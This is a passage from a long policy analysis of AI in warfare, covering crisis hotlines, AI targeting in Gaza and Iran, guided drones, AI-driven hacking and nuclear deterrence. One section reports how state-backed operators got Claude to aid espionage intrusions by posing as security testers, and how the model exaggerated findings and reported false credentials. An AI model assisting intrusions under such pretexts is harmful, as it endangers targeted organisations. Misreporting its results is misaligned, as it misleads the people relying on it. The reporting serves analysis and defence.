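In the right-hand column, the power may come back no sooner, but neither government attacks the other over a mistake. Much of that gain comes from two rules. Each government has the right to ask the other questions, and each promises not to counterattack for a fixed number of hours while a question is open. The promise would be harder to negotiate, and the September channel is not known to include anything like it.

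One thing that makes the procedure easier to follow in this example is that investigators could trace the servers the agent used. If the agent had used Tor, as the agents on the German wiki had discussed, American officials might still have been saying "we don't know yet" at hour 24. China would then have had to decide how long to wait.

### Unanswered calls, secrets and lies

The most common objection is that China won't answer the phone. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 balloon incident. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days, according to AsiaOne. Chinese officials seem no more willing to talk when China is the injured party. American officials could not reach their counterparts after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy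 in Belgrade in 1999.

Leaders could solve part of this problem by authorising duty officers in advance to acknowledge questions and pass on technical facts, since the first replies in an AI incident need little political judgement. A written notice also does some good even if nobody replies. In the example, Chinese engineers could have checked for themselves whether the commands stopped at 8.40. But no procedure can prevent a government from staying silent to show displeasure.

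Secrecy is a harder problem. Chu recommends dialogue partly because it helps Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, and a Chinese official could read this as a reason to say nothing. An injured country also reveals what its defences can detect when it asks about an incident. It can reveal less by naming on the form the kind of system affected but not its location. Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. That would be enough to identify and stop an agent, but probably not to prove why it was there.

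A government could also attack and then call it an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials think an attack and an accident equally likely, and that the United States would admit a real accident within six hours 80% of the time but falsely claim one after a real attack 40% of the time. A message admitting an accident then lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to 33%, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. Hearing no such admission within six hours raises it to 75%. The message is evidence of an accident as long as accidents produce it more often than attacks do. An early "we are investigating" also matters, because without it an honest government that is slow to reply will look guilty.

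Procedures can make lying harder. A government that claimed an accident would have to produce logs that matched what the victim's own machines had recorded, and few people would believe it if it claimed the same kind of accident again. They would not deter a government planning a single decisive blow, because it would have little reason to care about its credibility afterwards. A promise to hold off should therefore cover only counterattacks, and leave each country free to block intruders, disconnect its networks and put its forces on alert.

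## What AI has changed on the battlefield and in intelligence

The risk a government takes by accepting limits on AI, or by falling behind, depends partly on how much AI already helps the armies that have it. Armed forces have used it heavily in Ukraine, in Gaza, and in the American and Israeli war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Most figures on its use come from the armies that use the systems or the companies that sell them, and both have reasons to make the systems look good.

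### How a targeting system works

The best documented system is the American Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Going by CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the system works roughly like this:

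1. The software collects satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents, and puts them on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures for vehicles, launchers or people and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. A language model, until recently Anthropic's Claude, sorts the results. A commander can ask for every radar station or missile battery, ranked by importance.
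4. The software lists the aircraft and missiles that could reach a chosen target and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. An officer checks the target, picks a weapon and orders the strike on the same screen.
6. After the strike, the software goes through the damage reports and draws up a new list.

The gain is clearest in the first two steps, which are intelligence work. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Without software, nobody would look at most of them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

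The Maven software correctly identified objects in pictures about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The models have probably improved since.

Claims about staff reductions need more care. In the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. That would be a 600- to 1,200-fold reduction in staff time, compared with a roughly 100-fold reduction in staff in the exercises. The exercises had no real enemy, and Palantir sells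 the software. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were wrong.

### Gaza

Israel was the first country to produce targets this way on a large scale in a long war. Its army used a system called Habsora, "the Gospel", to propose buildings, and one called Lavender to mark people as suspected fighters. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026) also describes a companion to Lavender, "Where's Daddy?", which helped the army wait until a marked man had gone home. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new machine found 100 a day.

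The most detailed account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, in 2024. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters, that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew that about 10% of the markings were wrong. If those figures are right, up to about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify fighters and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

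The officers' figures don't show how many people died because of a wrong marking. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month of the war. But commanders had also decided to accept more civilian deaths per target, which would have raised the toll whatever system they used.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. A second CSIS analysis, CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, gives a reason to doubt that AI explains the number. On the first day the forces worked from Central Command's long-standing target list, and afterwards they settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day. Most of these figures for Israeli and American campaigns come from the governments that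 fought them:

| Campaign | Targets struck | Average per day | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 | Israeli military |
| Lebanon, first 24 hours, 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600 | Israeli military |
| Iran, first 24 hours, 2026 | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 | Press reports |
| Iran, first 38 days, 2026 | more than 13,000 | about 340 | White House |

The rows for Iran leave out Israel's own strikes there. Even so, Israel hit more targets on its first day in Lebanon than the United States did on its first day in Iran, and its daily average in Gaza was higher than the American average over 38 days. A high first-day total mainly reflects how many aircraft and missiles a country has ready and how long it has been compiling its target list.

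Software probably did not limit how many targets American forces struck after the first day. According to a Washington Post report cited by Rudaw, Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, up from fewer than 100. The new capacity was at least ten times the number of targets American forces were striking each day.

The effect on Iran's ability to fight is a better measure of success. CSIS found that Iran's drone and missile launches fell rapidly after the first four days, although they later recovered slightly and continued to damage energy facilities. It is unclear how much Maven contributed to the decline, and the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on its performance when Al-Monitor (2026) asked. The United States also controlled the air and was fighting a much weaker opponent, so a war against China would be a very different test.

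### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175, most of them children. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls.

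The fullest account of what went wrong comes from more than two dozen current and former officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells the investigation, some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a military facility. Maven took in the entry and recommended the school as a target for the first day. Some staff expected the software to flag outdated information, but it didn't. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The company has since changed the software to look for such inconsistencies.

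People had chances to stop the strike. Officials bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). ProPublica reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon programme that reviews strikes for danger to civilians by about 90%, from about 200 staff. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site.

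Former officials told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people had supplied the stale data. That fits Bloomberg's account, in which people also trusted the software to catch their mistake. Armies made this kind of error before they had AI. When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the targeting databases listed the embassy at its old address. The Iran strike differed in pace, because planners were rushing to finish a list of more than 1,000 targets for a war their own side was about to start.

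### Why cheap predictions make judgment matter more

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, warned of something like this years earlier. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarizes their account of a decision as having four parts: data about a situation, a prediction from the data, a judgment about what to do given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning makes prediction easy. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, because predictions are useless or dangerous without them. War often lacks both, so they expect armies that rely on AI to need people more than before.

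Minab fits their argument closely. Wrong data led to a wrong recommendation, and the people whose judgment might have caught the mistake had lost their jobs or were in a hurry. The earlier *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) also calls human judgment a strategic liability. An enemy who can't match an army's AI can still feed it false data or confuse the people who interpret its results.

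Judgment may not get the attention Goldfarb and Lindsay think it needs, for two reasons. Armies may not pay for it, as the cuts in Washington suggest. And an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations will tend to trust the machine, a habit known as automation bias. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality", according to Klare. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly warns that armies could give up human consideration for speed as these tools become routine.

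Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument also dates from before armies used language models. According to Military Times, Maven's language model ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. They would probably count much of that work as judgment rather than prediction. If language models do it well, the shortage of judgment will ease, but so far the public evidence shows only that they do it quickly.

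If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, having AI models a few months ahead of a rival's matters less in war than having clean data and experienced staff, which are harder to steal than model weights.

### Guided drones in Ukraine

Drones on the Ukrainian front use a simpler kind of AI. A pilot steers an ordinary small attack drone by watching its camera over a radio link. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is low, far from the pilot and close to enemy jammers. If the link fails, the pilot can no longer see or steer, and the drone usually misses.

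A guided drone flies the last stretch to its target itself. While the link between pilot and drone still works, the pilot marks the target on the screen. A small onboard computer stores what that part of the picture looks like, finds it again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. However, if jamming has cut the link, a pilot who learns of a civilian near the target can't call the drone off.

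Such guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. At the middle of those ranges, hitting three targets takes about 20 ordinary drones or four guided ones, so guidance would be worth buying unless it made a drone about five times as expensive. CSIS adds that precision is not very high and that troops settle for a "reasonable radius" around the target. These figures don't come from a trial in which similar drones attacked similar targets, and crews may save guided drones for the targets that suit them, but the gain is large enough that some would remain even after correcting for a good deal of such bias.

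Ukraine bought about 10,000 of these guided drones in 2024, or 0.5% of its drone purchases, and probably wanted to reach half in 2025, according to an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS in Breaking Defense (2025). Breaking Defense put the resulting increase in killing power at twelvefold or more, which looks too high. If Ukraine bought the same total number of drones and half of them hit 75% of the time instead of 15%, it would destroy about three times as many targets. The 2025 figure is also an estimate of a goal, so it doesn't show how many guided drones reached the front.

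The drones used in Ukraine are still far from fully autonomous. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard described the current stage as "task-level autonomy", in which software tracks, navigates or flies the last stretch and people do the rest. Some of the drones could not yet handle moving trucks when Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* appeared. Both armies use such drones, according to a New York Times report summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. One of Ukraine's most advanced, the Bumblebee, comes from a venture backed by Eric Schmidt, a co-author of the sabotage-deterrence proposal. AI guidance has given Ukraine an ordinary advantage that Russia has been able to copy.

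### Four contests that AI could change

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, offers a way to compare these wars. It follows up their 2025 working paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*, and examines whether AI favours quantity over quality, hiding over finding, dispersed over central command, and cyber defence over cyber attack.

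RAND's researchers expect AI to favour quantity over quality. They use Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War, in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives the example of 300 excellent robotic fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponent, against 950 cheaper ones. The first force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the second 950² = 902,500, so the larger force wins.

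A robotic fighter may also cost less than a crewed one. The researchers estimate that a Chinese J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much, so 950 robots would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Cheap aircraft used to need as many trained pilots as expensive ones, and AI removes the cost of those pilots.

The formula assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at every enemy, which a long-range missile fight may not allow. Ukraine's purchase of about two million drones a year supports the argument for numbers. Iran's attacks on Gulf states support it less, because some of those states reported stopping 80 to 90% of the drones and missiles, according to CSIS, though the rest still did damage. Large numbers of drones or missiles help most when the other side runs short of ways to shoot them down.

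RAND's researchers doubt the common expectation that AI will make the battlefield transparent. They imagine software that coordinates decoys, sends fake radio traffic and moves troops when no satellite is overhead. They also point out that combining reports from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method always solves it quickly. This is a weak argument, since an approximate answer is often accurate enough for targeting. Their better point is that even an extremely capable AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

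Accounts from Ukraine disagree about how well AI sees through camouflage. CSIS finds that AI helps drones see through camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye, if developers keep retraining it on new footage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. Each side adapts to the other, so one month's success rate may be wrong the next. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, treats widespread surveillance as a reason for armies to improve their deception.

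**Central and dispersed command.** RAND's researchers expect armies to keep a mixture, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. Headquarters and front-line units know different things, and more computing power doesn't change that. For example, Central Command had an excellent view of Iran on one screen but lacked a fact about the Minab school that analysts on its own side had recorded in 2019. A jammed drone is a small example of dispersed command, since the pilot sets the aim and the drone carries it out alone.

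**Cyber attack and defence.** An attacker needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code a defender has to protect. RAND's researchers think AI could help the defender by writing code with fewer flaws, though the AI that guards a network would also become a target. Most of the evidence on cyber attack and defence comes from outside these wars.

The researchers conclude that the advantage may go to whichever army reorganises best, regardless of who has the better algorithm. That should worry the United States, which has long relied on small numbers of very expensive weapons, and might help China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones.

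### What China plans and what it has

Chinese military writers call the next stage of war "intelligentized", following the "informatized" warfare of networks and precision weapons. The government's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", in which the Chinese military would use AI and large amounts of data to find and attack weak points in the network of sensors, headquarters and supply lines that American forces depend on. Maven does much the same job of finding weak points quickly.

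Less is certain about what Chinese units already use. The army showed uncrewed combat aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Earlier that year, the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI. These displays show that the machines exist, but not how many are in service or whether they work under jamming. RAND (2026) had to rely on open sources for its study of AI in the Chinese military. Some Chinese military scholars doubt that their forces have good enough data for these plans, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

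Chinese planners can study an American system in use against Iran, while American planners have to judge China mostly by its plans. Those plans describe what China hopes to do rather than what it can do, so American planners may overestimate its abilities.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how hard it is for one company to limit how a military uses its AI. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified American networks, and Claude had powered Maven's language features since late 2024. Anthropic's terms barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two renegotiated their contract in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

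The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given to an American company, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The label requires suppliers to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The talks were already tense before the war with Iran began, RTÉ reports, but American forces still used Claude in the war.

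Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

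OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply models for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would never again depend on a single model, so the next company to refuse a request will have even less influence.

Rivalry with China may not have been the main reason for the Pentagon's demand. Mass surveillance of Americans has little to do with fighting China, and the government has a serious argument that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, without a supplier's veto. The Pentagon also did not say that it wanted to remove people from targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said during the war that humans would always decide what to shoot. But he also praised AI for letting American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and a commander who values that speed will find it hard to accept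 a rule that adds a delay.

The pressure to drop restrictions is easier to see in Ukraine. If a rule required the pilot to be able to call off a drone until impact, the drone would need its radio link to the end, and jamming would bring its success rate back down towards 10–20%. Neither army can easily accept that while the other uses guided drones. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine had less than two years to master such weapons before they made the battlefield "totally ruthless".

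## What AI changes in cyber operations and nuclear deterrence

So far AI has mostly given armies advantages that their opponents could resist or copy. A lead in cyber operations or nuclear deterrence might be harder to undo. A state that could enter a rival's power grid, banks and military networks at will might disable the rival without a battle. A state that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once would no longer have to fear retaliation. AI is already changing cyber operations quickly, but its effect on nuclear deterrence is still mostly a forecast.

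### How AI finds software flaws

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read private data or take over a machine. Until recently, only a few experts could find the serious ones. They read the code, guessed where it might go wrong, wrote a test to check the guess and started again. Language models can now do most of this, and a company can run many copies at once.

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search for software flaws. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it before an attacker uses it. Defenders can also read their own source code, which attackers often can't. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed or haven't yet repaired.

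A test by the Israeli company A Security gives an idea of how many flaws defenders might miss. The company built practice web applications with 14 planted flaws each and gave several models the same leads to follow. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 13 of the 14 flaws in each run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 found about 12 per run, but over three runs it found every flaw at least once. Defenders should therefore search repeatedly and with several models. If their models are weaker than the attacker's, they will probably miss flaws that the attacker finds.

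Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. A hospital or power company may need months to install a fix, and a published fix shows attackers where the old flaw was. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, reports that experts expect more attacks soon and a better balance later. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, writes that by mid-September 2026 reports of flaws had reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion.

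### Spying with an American model

The best documented case of a state using AI to break into networks is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The operators got Anthropic's model, Claude, to help by posing as employees of security firms and presenting the work as defensive testing.

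People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example it worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that rate one person could in principle supervise more than 20 intrusions at once. But the operators breached only a handful of the roughly 30 targets, and they had to check everything because Claude often exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work.

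Anthropic had an interest in presenting the case as historic, but its account of Claude's failures is more credible because it reflects badly on its product. The company did not publish its evidence that the Chinese state was behind the group, and Beijing routinely denies such operations. Anthropic could watch the spies and close their accounts because they depended on an American service. It could not do this to a group running an open-weight model on the group's own computers.

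Less skilled people can now do some of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Martin reports that two of the group's operators appeared to be undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

### Mythos and who may use it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tools had tested five million times. The developers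 have since fixed both.

Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. It gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Access has changed several times since:

| 2026 | Who could use Mythos models |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | No customers. The White House barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended everyone |
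| Late June | Some "trusted" American firms |
| October | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks, in three tiers |
| December | Also vetted US public-sector security teams, through Amazon's government cloud |

The June directive also covered Fable 5, the public model (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Amazon's chief executive had warned officials that his researchers had got restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable, and officials also feared unauthorised Chinese access (Fortune, 2026). A government that treats a model as a strategic asset can evidently cut off its own defenders by accident. Parts of the National Security Agency, which runs much of America's electronic spying, lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). About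 two weeks after the ban, the government restored access for some American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026).

Some of Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the partners have repaired, and it expects the people who confirm flaws and approve repairs to be the bottleneck.

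### What the head start is worth

Restricted access lets one country's firms repair their systems while a rival's remain exposed, but how much this matters depends on whose software is involved. If an American bank and a Chinese bank both run Linux, both benefit when a Mythos user repairs a flaw in it, because the repair is public. But the Chinese bank's engineers can't use Mythos to look for flaws in the bank's own payment software, while an American agency with access could. China's telephone networks and domestic operating systems are exposed in the same way.

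The leading country gains an advantage in a cyber conflict by repairing flaws in its own systems and finding them in its rival's. It can do more damage and has less to fear from retaliation. If each country now holds back partly because the other could respond in kind, a large enough gap would remove some of that restraint.

The gap has been short so far. In July 2026, a British and American study scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2% in cyber tests, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Z.AI released GLM-5.3 the next month. In one of Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). The difference was much larger on longer simulated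 attacks, where GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. GLM-5.3 was also released roughly four months after Mythos Preview was announced, so American firms had about that long to repair the flaws they found. Chinese firms can now use GLM-5.3 to check their own software, but criminals can use it too because its weights are public. American developers now have stronger models, so China remains exposed to whatever flaws the newest ones can find.

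### How Beijing reads the restriction

Chinese technology writers mostly believed Anthropic's claims, even while officials still suspected hype, but some writers were cynical about the company's motive. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, imagined Amodei ranking customers by payment and values before protecting them, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too" (translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*).

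By August, officials in Beijing saw such models as potential offensive weapons and were asking why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes, according to unnamed people cited in NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*. They were also considering sanctions on American AI companies if Washington acted against Chinese ones. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he listed AI's threat to the Communist Party's political control first.

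Beijing's suspicion has some basis. Anthropic presents Project Glasswing as defensive, but the same announcement calls for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. In August Trump also authorised vetted private companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal networks under government supervision, as Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* describes. Even if Anthropic takes no part, a Chinese planner could find it harder to tell American technology firms from American cyber forces. Sixteen days after Trump's authorisation, China revised its law on mobilising civilians for defence, but the timing may be a coincidence because governments rarely draft a law that fast.

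Paul Triolo suggested in DigiChina's forum that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. But a model good enough to protect Chinese networks could also help Chinese spies attack American ones. American firms could instead search Chinese software for flaws and report them, though the firms would know about the flaws before China did. Sharing fixes for software that both countries use avoids both problems, and much of this already happens through public updates.

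China will probably build its own version of the programme. Guests on a ChinaTalk podcast in July expected the state to run it and to give ministries and state-owned companies access first. In Amodei's plan, democracies would share AI cyber defences with one another and offer them to other countries that accept the group's standards. For now, that excludes China.

### Why hidden missiles keep the peace

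Amodei also compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. The comparison leaves out nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has to be careful with Russia on anything Russian leaders consider vital.

Russia's second-strike capability threatens any attacker with the loss of its cities. The number of warheads matters less than whether enough would survive a first strike, so nuclear powers hide them in submarines, drive them around on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. An economic lead can't cancel this threat as long as it is believable.

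Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. They explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A state could defeat a rival's second strike by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and its forces, or shooting down whatever it launched. AI could help with each, but they think the attacker would still face too much uncertainty to act.

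### Finding every launcher

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that scan for surface wakes. But the ocean is enormous and the drones have limited endurance. A navy protecting its submarines can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

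Missile trucks are a better target for AI, because systems such as Maven already pick out vehicles in satellite images. Software that narrowed the search could also reduce the number of warheads an attacker would need. But a country can counter this cheaply, even if its AI is worse than the attacker's, by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving its trucks faster.

The attacker also has to find everything at the same moment. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance against each. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated. A sensor that worked everywhere would improve the odds, but a decoy that fooled it once would probably fool it many times. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets, so a president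 would have to trust an untested system.

One of the better objections to Winter-Levy and Lalwani is that a first strike might not have to be perfect. Many scholars think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons is pointless because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could make American threats more believable well before it made a first strike safe. Winter-Levy acknowledges that this question is political and that specialists still disagree about it.

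### Missile defence and the cost of a shield

Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, possibly among decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but the attacker controls what the decoys look like and can disguise them in tests.

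The most ambitious reply is that AI could make a successful first strike affordable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such a strike is physically possible, but that nobody has been able to afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors it would take. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. AI could do much of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware, which would lower costs for the state leading in AI while its rival's stayed the same. Pimpale gives the hypothetical example of a $100,000 interceptor, and expects military hardware to become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

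Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller effect. A tenfold fall in cost would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, research and administration make up 49 to 69% of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three, and the interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. Pimpale replies that parts would become cheaper too, since much of their price is also engineering and testing. That helps his case, but a tenfold cut would require production costs to fall by 70 to 80%. A leading state that was much richer than its rival could also pay for interceptors that cost more than the missiles they stop.

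Rivals would see most of this coming, because nobody can secretly put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. They could respond by building more missiles or using weapons that avoid the shield, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon. Rivals would find it much harder to notice a state getting better at analyzing the intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks this could create a dangerous period in which one state can find its rival's forces and the rival doesn't know it needs to move them.

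### Attacks on command systems

A state might also try to block the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, and AI does not make them easier to destroy.

Hacking is the most likely way for AI to affect nuclear stability. Winter-Levy thinks an intrusion might delay a response long enough for other attacks to work. But an intruder can't test the method on the real network, and a country that discovered the intrusion could take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Retaliation also may not depend on the network. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if the country is destroyed, and in the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch if its leaders had been killed.

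James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems explains much of this rivalry, also expects nuclear rivals to remain vulnerable to each other's weapons after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people). In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he worries more that such AI could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands.

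### The danger of expecting a breakthrough

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence even if it never finds a submarine, because deterrence depends on what leaders believe. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a state could become less confident that it could retaliate if a rival could reliably locate its missile submarines. The state's leaders may act before anyone has proved that the rival can do this, because new submarines and missiles take years to build.

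The obvious response is to build a larger arsenal. In the example above, doubling the launchers from 100 to 200 cuts the chance of a perfect strike from 37% to 13%. But the rival sees 100 new launchers that could also be used to attack, and may build more of its own.

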